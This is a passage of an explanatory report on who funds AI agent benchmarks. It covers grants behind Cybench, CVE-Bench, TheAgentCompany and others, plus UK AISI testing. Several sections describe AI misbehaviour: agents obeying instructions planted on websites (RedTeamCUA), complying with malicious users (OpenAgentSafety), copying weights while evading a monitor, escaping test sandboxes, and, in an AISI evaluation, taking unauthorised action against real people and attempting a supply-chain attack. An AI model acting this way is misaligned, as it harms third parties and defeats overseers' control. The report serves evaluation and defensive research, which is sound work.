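The funder's text for the 2025 call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, lists Cybench and LAB-Bench as products of the earlier call. The papers on TheAgentCompany and CVE-Bench acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and their subjects and senior researchers match the grants to Carnegie Mellon and Illinois. CVE-Bench appeared in March 2025, a month before Kang's second award, so his earlier $800,000 grant is the better match.

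Some other matches between grants and benchmarks are plausible. Narayanan helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Either would suit a grant for an "AI R&D capabilities benchmark". Kim and Schuster, who lead the Boston grant, helped create RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend machine-learning papers. Liang's group followed Cybench with BountyBench, which uses security flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The grant records are too general to confirm any of these matches, and one researcher can hold several grants, as Kang does.

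Good Ventures dates the Stanford award to July 2024, and Cybench came out that August. A benchmark like that takes more than a month to build and test, so either the team had started with other funding or the recorded date is much later than the decision. TheAgentCompany came out a more typical nine months after its recorded award, and CVE-Bench came out 14 months after.

### Tests of hacking

Cybench has 40 puzzles from four "capture the flag" contests, in which contestants break into a program, website or encrypted file to find a hidden string of text. The agent works on a virtual machine where it can run commands, and a script checks the string it submits.

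Cybench avoided most of the usual work of writing tasks by using existing contest puzzles. The contest organisers had recorded how long the first team took to solve each puzzle, which provided a human baseline without further testing. The times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. They can understate difficulty, because the fastest of many teams is quicker than a typical professional, or overstate it, because a team's recorded time may include hours spent on other puzzles.

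Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models first tested, solving seven of the 40 puzzles (17.5%). Without help, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also divided the puzzles into steps to see how far an agent got on a puzzle it failed. This fit the preference for a continuous scale in Open Philanthropy's call.

CVE-Bench is closer to real software than contest puzzles, which always have a solution and usually contain clues left by the designer. Zhu and colleagues collected 40 critical flaws from a public catalogue of security faults and installed each vulnerable web application in a sealed environment. The agent has to carry out one of eight kinds of attack, such as stealing files, changing a database or logging in as an administrator, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

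Zhu and colleagues tested agents both with and without a short description of each flaw. Agents given the description were like an attacker who reads a public warning before the owner has installed the repair. The best agent succeeded on up to 13% of the 40 flaws, or about five.

The difference between the two conditions matters for safety because an attacker who needs a description of a flaw threatens owners who are slow to install repairs, while one who can work without it threatens everybody. However, the flaws in CVE-Bench were already public when Zhu and colleagues chose them. A model trained after a flaw was published might recall it from its training data, in which case the second condition would no longer test discovery.

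BountyBench covers 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties, and it scores agents separately on finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it. In the first results, the best agent at repair fixed 90% of the flaws, while the best at detection found 5%. An average of these scores would not show how well agents perform at the ability that matters most to attackers.

### A test of biology research

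FutureHouse used its grant, the largest in the table, to build LAB-Bench, a benchmark of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about practical work in biology. Its eight categories include finding facts in recent papers, reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences, and spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The hardest category contains 41 problems about planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA.

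Every question includes an option to decline to answer for lack of information. FutureHouse can therefore report both accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right has an accuracy of 30% and a precision of 75%. A scientist might prefer it to a model that attempts all 100 and gets 45 right, because more than half of the second model's answers are wrong.

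Human biologists answered samples of the questions and did better than the models in most categories. FutureHouse published about 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to detect contamination. It did this before Open Philanthropy began requiring private tasks in 2025.

LAB-Bench also fits the 2023 call awkwardly because a model can answer each question in a single written reply. The call excluded such tests unless the builder also ran an agent on them. Some questions suit an agent, such as those that require searching a biological database. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than planning an experiment unaided, so a high score supports weaker conclusions than the funder wanted. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that LAB-Bench measures precursors of dangerous ability, including the design of scientific protocols.

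### A test of office work

TheAgentCompany is the closest in the portfolio to the call's original aim, and its $547,452 grant was one of the smaller ones. That is about $3,100 for each of its 175 tasks, although the money may have paid for other work too. The Stanford grant was more than five times as large, and Cybench has only 40 tasks, all ready-made puzzles, so the grant presumably paid for much more than that benchmark.

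In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 24% of the tasks and scored 34% with partial credit. A typical attempt took about 30 steps and cost more than $6. Agents did better on software engineering than on administration or finance, although many people would find the clerical tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suggested this was because developers had trained and tested their models heavily on code, and because far less material on office work is public.

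Agents struggled with the document website, where they sometimes could not close pop-up windows, and with conversations in which a colleague's reply required a follow-up. In one task, an agent could not find the right person to ask in the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

The sceptics and worried experts whose dispute had prompted the call could interpret a score of 24% differently. A sceptic might conclude that agents fail three-quarters of ordinary office tasks in a simplified company, while a worried expert might reply that agents barely existed two years earlier and could already do a quarter of the work. However, the call cited preliminary evidence, from a follow-up to the forecasting tournament described earlier, that harder and more realistic tests can change people's minds.

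### Tests of research and forecasting

Several grants paid for tests of whether agents can check or extend published research. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data behind a paper and has to answer questions about the output. The benchmark has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the agent only has to read existing results, while at the hardest it has to install the right software and work out how to run the code. The best agent in the first results scored 60% at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest.

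CORE-Bench gets three tasks of varying difficulty from each paper by changing how much help the agent receives. Most of the drop in agents' scores as help was reduced came from setting up and running the code, which human researchers find tedious.

RExBench has 12 tasks, close to the smallest number the call allowed. In each, the agent must implement a new experiment that builds on an existing paper. All nine agents in the first results failed most of the tasks, and even with hints from people the best succeeded on fewer than 40%.

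The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, received $1.7 million over two years to test whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Its ReplicatorBench covers replication in the social and behavioural sciences. The agent finds the information it needs, registers a plan, analyses the data according to that plan, and compares the result with the original claim. Registering a plan, for agents as for human researchers, is meant to prevent choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the desired answer.

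The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes the project's current work as a second benchmark, which tests whether agents reach consistent conclusions when the same data allow several reasonable analyses. Tests of agents as peer reviewers and as designers of original studies are planned for later. If the two-year grant ran from the award date, it ended in July 2026. Two of the three abilities it was meant to cover were still listed as future phases, so the money may have run out before the planned work was finished.

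Forecasting tests differ because their questions expire. *ForecastBench* (2024) scores models' probability estimates for future events once the outcomes are known. Contamination is hardly possible because the answers do not exist when the models make their forecasts. In the first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best model.

ForecastBench needs continual upkeep because its questions are about future events. A fixed set of 1,000 questions would be nearly useless after the events had happened, so its builders have to write or generate new ones and collect the outcomes for as long as it runs. Open Philanthropy's grant pays for three years of maintenance and updating, according to the paper. No other benchmark in the table has a comparable public commitment to upkeep.

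The paper does not identify the grant. The obvious candidate is the $100,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for joint work with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory on a forecasting benchmark. Over three years, that would come to about $33,000 a year, well short of an engineer's salary, so the process must be largely automatic or have other funding.

### Use in government tests before release

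The clearest evidence that anyone relied on the grants' results is from government testing. In late 2024 the UK and US AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and both tests included LAB-Bench and Cybench. Coefficient Giving says testers have also used other tasks from the first call privately. The funder has an interest in reporting such successes, but the two benchmarks also appear in the institutes' published reports.

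Cybench had been public for only a few months by then. The institutes had their own private tasks, but a public benchmark let them compare a new model with results other people could reproduce. It also saved them from building everything themselves in the short time a developer allows before a release.

The US institute reported that o1 solved 18 of Cybench's 40 puzzles (45%), while the best of the other models it tested solved 14 (35%). If the puzzles were a random sample of hacking problems, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it would be weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking in general. Comparing the two models puzzle by puzzle would give a more precise answer.

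The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered five of LAB-Bench's eight categories. The model still trailed people in three of the five, which a tester could cite as reassurance. To judge the danger, a tester would need to know whether the other two included a step that holds back people trying to make a weapon, and multiple-choice questions reveal little about that.

Both developers released their models, and the institutes published their reports afterwards. No public evidence suggests that a score on either benchmark delayed a release or changed a safeguard. Stronger evidence of influence would be a company policy or law that requires a specific action when a model reaches a set score on a named benchmark. The institutes' use of the benchmarks is weaker evidence, but it shows that experts with access to unreleased models and a choice of tests thought these two worth running.

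### Grants after the 2025 call

One later benchmark grant clearly came from the February 2025 call. In June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, Open Philanthropy recommended $3,390,000 over three years for work led by Dawn Song on a test of AI hacking. The grant is larger than any in the table and a year longer than the first call allowed. The benchmark is meant to cover an entire attack, as the February 2025 call had asked. The extra year could leave time for repairs after release, though the grant record mentions only creating the benchmark.

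Good Ventures lists a much larger sum, $10,943,400 over two years, for the OpenMined Foundation to apply secure enclaves and its own software, PySyft, to evaluations of the most advanced models. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot inspect. An outside tester could use one to run private tasks on a company's private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. This would reduce the problem that arose with FrontierMath, where testing or commissioning gave a developer access to the questions.

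The OpenMined grant continues support that began in September 2023, and its record does not mention the 2025 call, but it fits the call's third area, better access for outside testers. The grant is nearly half the size of the total traced to the first call, which suggests that the funder had come to see lack of access as a major obstacle. Many benchmarks could use the technology if it works, but it would be of little use without good tests.

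*Canary*, from the US research institute RAND, describes a related joint project with METR to develop methods and tools for finding risks in new systems before release, with an emphasis on biosecurity. No public grant record connects the project to the 2025 call.

Existing benchmarks received much smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy's list of grants on AI risk includes $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for benchmark improvements, and the $70,000 for FrontierMath. These two grants together equal about 0.5% of the traced money from the 2023 call. SecureBio received another $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological abilities. The grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for improving benchmarks and publishing results, at least when someone proposed a specific project.

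### How to judge the portfolio

Counting papers is the easiest method but the least informative. If the traced $22.5 million produced only the six linked benchmarks, they cost about $3.7 million each on average. If each of the 23 grants produced a benchmark, the average would be about $1 million. Neither figure accounts for the benchmarks' quality, and the range is wide only because nobody has published a list of results. Open Philanthropy could easily have narrowed it by asking each recipient to report what it had released.

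The number of users is a better sign of success, because running an agent benchmark takes money and effort. By this measure, Cybench and LAB-Bench are the most successful. Cybench and CVE-Bench also won prizes at SafeBench. But a benchmark can have many users because it is easy to install, or because a developer's model does well on it. A specialised test with three users may matter more if one of them is a government deciding how to respond to a dangerous model.

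Influence on decisions is the outcome closest to what the funder wanted and the hardest to measure. Officials rarely attribute a choice to one test, and a benchmark that gives early warning may lead to changes that nobody announces. An evaluator could ask the institutes and companies what they would have done differently without a given benchmark. The answers would be more useful if collected soon after each test, before people forgot which evidence had mattered.

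The hardest part is working out what people would have built anyway. Other groups were already testing models on capture-the-flag puzzles before Cybench, and Neubig's group had built WebArena before the call. FutureHouse builds AI tools for scientists and needed a way to measure them. In all three cases, the grant may have made the benchmark larger, better or earlier without being the reason it exists. The counter-argument is that size and timing matter a good deal. Without the grant, a small team might have written 30 office tasks instead of 175, and a hacking test that arrived a year later would have missed the institutes' first joint evaluations.

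Comparing the funded teams with applicants whom Open Philanthropy narrowly turned down could help estimate how many benchmarks the grants added. Suppose, with invented figures, that 16 of the 23 funded projects produced a good benchmark, and that eight of 20 narrowly rejected teams did so without the grant. At that 40% rate, about nine of the funded projects would have succeeded anyway. The grants would then have added seven benchmarks rather than 16, at a cost of $3.2 million each instead of $1.4 million. The funded teams were presumably somewhat stronger, so they might have succeeded more often without help than the rejected teams did. Some rejected teams would also have found money elsewhere, which the funder needs to know too.

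Such a comparison should also record how long each benchmark stayed useful. A team that released a benchmark in 2024 and then abandoned it has the same publication record as one that still repairs its benchmark and tests new models on it in 2026. The two-year grants awarded in 2024 had all reached their planned end by October 2026, so the funder could now ask each recipient who answers fault reports, when they last tested a new model, and who pays for this work.

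## What other foundations, industry funds and companies built

Since 2023, other foundations, a fund backed by the largest AI developers, and several companies and investors have also paid outsiders for agent benchmarks. Their public records are thinner than Open Philanthropy's, and some have never stated what they spent. But researchers usually thank their sponsors in their papers, so readers can often trace a benchmark to its funder.

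### Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. It chose 27 projects for its first AI safety programme, averaging about $370,000 each, according to *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Grantees also got computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. Some of the money went to work that Open Philanthropy's 2023 call had excluded, such as tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests or resist trickery.

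The clearest result is *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which credits both the programme and DARPA. It gives an agent a browser, a file system, a command line and a messaging tool, and has it deal with simulated users and colleagues, some malicious. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models complied. Across all the tasks, the models behaved unsafely 49% to 73% of the time.

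These rates are probably too low, because the benchmark relies partly on a language model as judge. Human experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's attempts rated about 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1, as the judge, rated 36% unsafe. The model judges often missed cases in which an agent carried out a harmful request without first saying it would.

*RedTeamCUA* (2025), which lists a Schmidt Sciences award among its funding, tests whether instructions planted on a website can hijack an agent that operates a computer. It reuses the desktop from OSWorld and websites from WebArena and TheAgentCompany. Open Philanthropy's grant for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, therefore also helped this security benchmark.

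The team was still testing new models in 2026. On 50 of the most effective attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 each carried out the planted instructions 25 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to carry them out because it got lost on the way to the right page or could not finish the harmful task. Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in all 25 cases where it did not obey, an improvement that the identical 50% scores don't show.

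Schmidt Sciences also contributed to two projects that Open Philanthropy supported. Zhu and colleagues credit both funders for CVE-Bench, which came out a month after Schmidt Sciences announced its awards, so the team had probably done most of the work before the announcement. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* received money from both funders and from Princeton, and free use of OpenAI's models. After finishing their runs, the leaderboard's team used a language model to search the logs and found that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, so they had to discard the results.

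The programme has since grown. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) reports awards of up to $1 million for focused studies and $1 million to more than $5 million for larger projects lasting several years. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* asks for evaluations with both construct validity and predictive validity, the latter meaning that a score should forecast how a system will behave in use.

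The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, asks grant applicants to consider how long a benchmark will stay useful. Under its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations*, they must justify building a new benchmark when they could extend an old one, and explain why AI progress will not quickly saturate it. The foundation suggests a difficulty scale that can rise as agents improve. Applicants must also specify which other agents the tested agent will meet. A cooperation score means little without this information, because an agent that bargains well with copies of itself may do badly against an unfamiliar agent that tries to exploit it.

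The guidelines do not list any finished benchmark that the Cooperative AI Foundation has paid for. In June 2026 the foundation opened a call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, offers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million per project, depending on the tier. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* puts realistic test environments first among four research areas, because progress in the other three is hard to compare without them. Applications closed on 9 August 2026, too recently for the call to have produced a finished benchmark.

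### Money from AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, jointly fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023. The fund totals more than $10 million, including contributions from Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropists, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

In its first round, in 2024, the fund invited specific researchers to apply. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes two results. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about solving problems in virology lab work, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Both measure what a model knows, and neither is an agent benchmark.

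Two open calls followed in late 2024. One, on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project. The other, on agents, offered up to $500,000 and covered safety tests as well as methods for verifying an agent's identity and detecting tampering (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). Both limited projects to one year and to models already released. A team that took nine months to build a benchmark would have three months left to find its faults, and it could not use the grant to test a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

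The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals and chose 11, worth over $5 million in total. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (Frontier Model Forum, December 2025) lists a SecureBio project on whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a University of Illinois project on the hacking risks of agents that operate computers. No published agent benchmark appears to credit the fund, though these two projects may still produce one.

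Anthropic started its own programme in July 2024. The announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, gives no budget or grant period. The programme's first priority was tests for the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy, which determine the precautions the company must take as its models become more capable. Anthropic also wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks, and software that would let experts write tests without programming. Grantees could consult Anthropic's specialists. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the company had appointed a full-time coordinator and was open to investing in promising projects or buying them.

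No grantee or finished benchmark from Anthropic's initiative seems to be public. Some of the tests may be private, which would make sense for questions about weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company spent or whether the programme worked.

### Investors and companies that sell to AI developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes grants to open-source AI projects without taking a stake in them. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) lists the team behind SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, and the head of the ARC Prize among the recipients, but does not give the amounts. Both benchmarks were already well known, and money for an established team can pay for upkeep that a grant for a new benchmark would not cover. The SWE-bench award also covered SWE-agent, the same team's software-writing agent.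 An investor in AI companies has no reason to object to funding an agent, whereas Open Philanthropy would not pay for a project whose main aim was a better one.

The Laude Institute, a nonprofit that Andy Konwinski of the K Prize co-founded, makes quick grants called Slingshots and gives recipients computing, engineering and product advice. In return, according to AI News' *Laude Institute announces first batch of ‘Slingshots’ AI grants* (2025), recipients pledge to produce something usable, such as a start-up or open-source software. The first batch of 15 projects emphasised evaluation and included Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks carried out by typing commands. Laude Institute's *Slingshots // ONE* states that Terminal-Bench went from an idea to an industry standard in 126 days. This is the funder's own verdict on a project that Konwinski helped to build, but AI companies do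 use the benchmark widely.

The second batch included SREGym, a test of agents that keep computer services running, and Harbor, a general framework for agent tests that grew out of Terminal-Bench. The institute does not appear to have published the sizes of individual grants.

Snorkel AI, a company that helps AI developers build training data and environments, launched Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026 with a $3 million commitment, which it raised to $30 million in October. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* lists more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development. If the original $3 million covered all of them, the average was about $120,000 per benchmark.

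Those amounts are the estimated value of services, not cash, according to Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* for the original programme. Snorkel AI provides experts who write and check data, engineers' time, and computing credits from partner companies. In principle, these services could cover most of the task writing, engineering and baselines in the sample budget of $823,000 for 40 tasks. They would not pay the project lead's $150,000 salary or a maintainer's salary. Snorkel AI could also end a team's participation at any time.

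The programme has nevertheless produced results quickly. Snorkel AI (2026) listed these among its first projects:

- Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,500 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, which over 300 experts wrote or checked
- OSWorld 2.0, with 108 long tasks on a computer, spread over 31 simulated websites and ordinary desktop software
- Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrected 28 tasks and added continuous checks.

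The last of these is a repair, and Snorkel AI has since begun offering repairs as a service. Its red team looks for broken graders, leaked answers and outdated tasks in other people's benchmarks and helps the builders fix them. Benchmark teams can get this help without proposing a new test.

### What each kind of funder asks for

| Funder | Sum | Main aim | Length of support | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
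| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | Research on testing AI for safety | Not stated | OpenAgentSafety; RedTeamCUA and CVE-Bench in part |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Risks of released models | One year at most in open calls | None known |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Safety of interacting agents | Not stated | None yet |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Tests for its safety levels, and general ability | Not stated | None known |
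| Andreessen Horowitz, 2025 | Not stated | Open-source AI outside the major laboratories | Not stated | Support for SWE-bench and ARC |
| Laude Institute | Not stated | Research that becomes a usable product | Not stated | Terminal-Bench, SREGym |
| Snorkel AI, 2026 | $30 million, mainly or wholly in services | Open tests of long, realistic work | Not stated | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and others |

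The commercial programmes have paid for much of what Open Philanthropy originally wanted. Little of the money from its 2023 call went to tests of common professions, but three years later Snorkel AI was supporting tests of professional work across dozens of industries. This fits the argument that donors should not pay for tests that companies would build anyway, although a donor who left the work to companies in 2023 would have had to wait until 2026 for Agents' Last Exam. Philanthropic and public funders paid for most of the tests of whether agents can be hijacked or will help a malicious colleague.

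Funders also disagree about what makes a good benchmark. Anthropic preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 items to tests with 100, and wanted them to run automatically. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept ten or twenty tasks with human judges. A developer may run a test on many versions of a model during training, so it benefits from cheap, precise scores. A foundation that wants to persuade sceptics may prefer a few tasks that are impressive in themselves.

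Shared infrastructure attracts money from both sides because Harbor and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are useful to anyone who tests agents. Several funders also support the same few teams. FutureHouse and SecureBio have had money from both Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund, and researchers at the University of Illinois have had money from those two and Schmidt Sciences. A team with several sponsors can continue if one leaves. But the groups behind the totals in the table overlap, and a funder that counts a shared benchmark as its own result will overstate what its money achieved.

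### Whether the payer shapes the test

Company funding raises the most concern when the company chooses the subject. When Anthropic launched its initiative, SiliconANGLE (2024) objected that researchers might have to accept Anthropic's definitions of AI safety. All funders choose subjects, and Open Philanthropy drew up its own list of dangerous abilities in 2025. But Anthropic has a stake in the results, because a high score on a test of such abilities could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

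Anthropic asked for tests on which a high score would convince experts that a model could cause a major incident. It argued, reasonably, that high scores on earlier tests had usually not worried experts. Open Philanthropy reached the same conclusion in 2025. However, a harder test also lets a developer go longer before its model triggers a precaution. Without published grants, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the harder tests made its warnings more accurate or only delayed them.

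There is less sign that sponsors influenced results, since projects OpenAI supported reported some findings unfavourable to it. OpenAI gave Schmidt Sciences' grantees access to its models, yet *OpenAgentSafety* reported that OpenAI's o3-mini behaved unsafely in 80.7% of tasks with a malicious user, compared with 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *RedTeamCUA*'s main experiment found GPT-4o the easiest model to hijack, at 66%, and OpenAI's Operator the hardest, at 7.6%. OpenAI also gave usage credits to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered the best accuracy for its price on seven of nine benchmarks and GPT-5 on only four.

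Free usage can still affect which models a team tests. Credits from OpenAI do not pay for Anthropic's models, and the leaderboard's team had to skip one of those on its most expensive benchmark. A team with little cash will therefore find it easier to test the donor's models. A funder could prevent this by giving money that can be spent on any model.

The AI Safety Fund's terms protected researchers' independence better than a direct grant from a developer would. Several companies and philanthropists pooled their money, applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, and the calls stated that criticism of the funders would not rule out an award. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, now manages the fund, which is meant to pay for independent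 research on those companies.

One of the fund's grantees, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, has published findings that embarrassed Google, a contributor to the fund. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own tests of manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 for further evaluations. FAR.AI's evaluations test conversation rather than agents, but this case is better evidence of a test changing a developer's conduct than anything on record for the agent benchmarks in Open Philanthropy's portfolio.

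Snorkel AI has a different conflict of interest. It works with the laboratories that compete to have the best model, though it does not compete itself, and those laboratories use popular benchmarks to decide what kind of data to buy next. According to a Snorkel AI job advertisement, the person who runs the grants programme is responsible for its "go-to-market motion", a sales term for bringing a product to customers. Chris Ré, a co-founder of the company, sits on the steering committee alongside academics from other universities.

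Snorkel AI's terms protect builders in ways that OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath did not. Builders own what they make, can publish it, and are expected to acknowledge Snorkel AI's support, so the funding should be disclosed. But they must release everything they create in the programme under an open licence, which seems to rule out the private tasks that Open Philanthropy required in 2025.

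## What governments have paid for

Governments have paid for agent evaluations through salaries, contracts and grants. The UK has the best-documented record, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own tests, buys research from others and has run three grant schemes. The research agency ARIA has also looked for a contractor to run agent tests as an ongoing service.

### Tests that AISI builds itself

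AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. By May 2025 they had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills, according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. The tasks include finding software flaws, gathering information about a target and writing malicious software, and the hardest require roughly an expert's skill. AISI can run the tests quickly before a model's release, but it found that they often fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities. It therefore also has security and AI specialists work directly with the model to see how little human help it needs to finish a task.

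To test whether an agent could copy itself across the internet, AISI broke the ability down into smaller ones and wrote 50 tasks to cover them, using simulated websites and networks. In one, the agent has to do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without alerting a second model that monitors it. The breakdown matters because failing at one step can stop the whole process. In a hypothetical three-step replication, an agent that manages two steps 90% of the time and the third 5% of the time has an average score of 62%, but it completes the whole sequence only 4% of the time if the steps are independent.

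AISI has continued this work since then, according to its *Blog*. In early 2026 it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack. By early May, two models had completed one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish. In March AISI also introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments used to evaluate them.

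Later that year, during a routine hacking evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. In October AISI described changes to the security of its testing environment and the work that remained. A funder that pays a university to test similar abilities takes on some of the same risk, and a budget that covers only tasks and graders leaves no money for securing the testing environment.

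### The contract with Rethink Priorities

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which AISI is part, signed its contract with the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities on 1 July 2025. DSIT's award notice lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT used an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers instead of advertising the contract separately.

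DSIT weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value (wider benefits to the public) at 10%. Suppose one bid scores 85 out of 100 for quality and costs £5 million, another scores 70 and costs £3 million, and they tie on social value. Under a common formula, the cheaper bid scores 100 for price and the other scores 100 × 3/5 = 60. Leaving out social value, the expensive bid gets 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 71.5 points and the cheaper one gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 69, so the higher-quality bid wins despite costing two-thirds more. These weights suit benchmark work because a cheap but faulty grader can make the results useless.

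The notice describes the work only as research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security, so outsiders cannot tell which tests the £5 million paid for, or whether any were agent benchmarks. AISI has also paid for smaller studies. In 2024 it funded Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their work and how to test the relevant abilities. The interviews could help a test builder choose what to measure before paying anyone to write tasks.

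### Three grant schemes and few agent benchmarks

AISI opened its first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety grants, in October 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the starting budget as £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. More than 300 teams applied for grants of up to £200,000. According to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 to fund.

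Judging by their titles, six of the 20 projects concern AI agents, but only two of those are about evaluating them. One, at the University of Oxford, is about agents that operate computers. Its leader, Adel Bibi, expected it to produce new evaluation methods and to work towards certifying such agents, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. The other, led by Yali Du at King's College London, is about how groups of agents cooperate. Du also co-wrote *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers situations where each agent serves its own user well but the group ends up worse off. The paper fits the subject of the grant, but a link between them is unconfirmed. The other four projects cover games, court decisions, telecoms and the reliability of information.

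The small number is unsurprising, because most agent benchmarks measure what individual models can do. In its invitation to apply, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, AISI asked for research on the wider risks of using AI in society, "beyond the capabilities of individual models".

The Challenge Fund came closer to paying for tests. It opened in March 2025 with a budget of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and closed on 1 August, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the budget would cover between 25 and 100 grants. AISI named evaluations among the things it hoped to develop with outside researchers. It does not appear to have published a list of awards, so outsiders cannot tell how many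 funded benchmarks.

AISI's *Grants* sets out the programme's terms, which are stricter than those of a typical foundation grant. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money. An AISI researcher worked with each shortlisted team on its full application. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. This lets AISI stop paying when the work stops, but a small nonprofit has to cover the first month's salaries itself unless it qualifies for advance payment based on need. The maximum grant, about $260,000, would cover roughly a third of the $823,000 sample budget for 40 long tasks.

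The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI launched it in July 2025 to support research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is about £450,000 per project. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists benchmark design as one of eleven research areas. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, AISI asked for tests of systems whose work people cannot easily check, including models that might try to deceive their testers.

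Seven of the 60 projects have detailed public descriptions from AISI or the recipients. AISI described a design for a safer AI system, an economic study of rules and incentives, and a more predictable way of training models. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training goes wrong and a study of the data needed to learn people's preferences. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes an economics project on how people and AI systems interact. Only the project at the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, is due to produce benchmarks. Five researchers will work full-time for two years on whether models can tell that they are being tested, and will publish their benchmarks, data and methods. This could help anyone who builds agent benchmarks, because an agent that behaves well only during a test would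 get a misleadingly good safety score. Seven descriptions are too few to estimate what share of the 60 projects will produce benchmarks.

| Scheme | Budget | Size of grant | Projects | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
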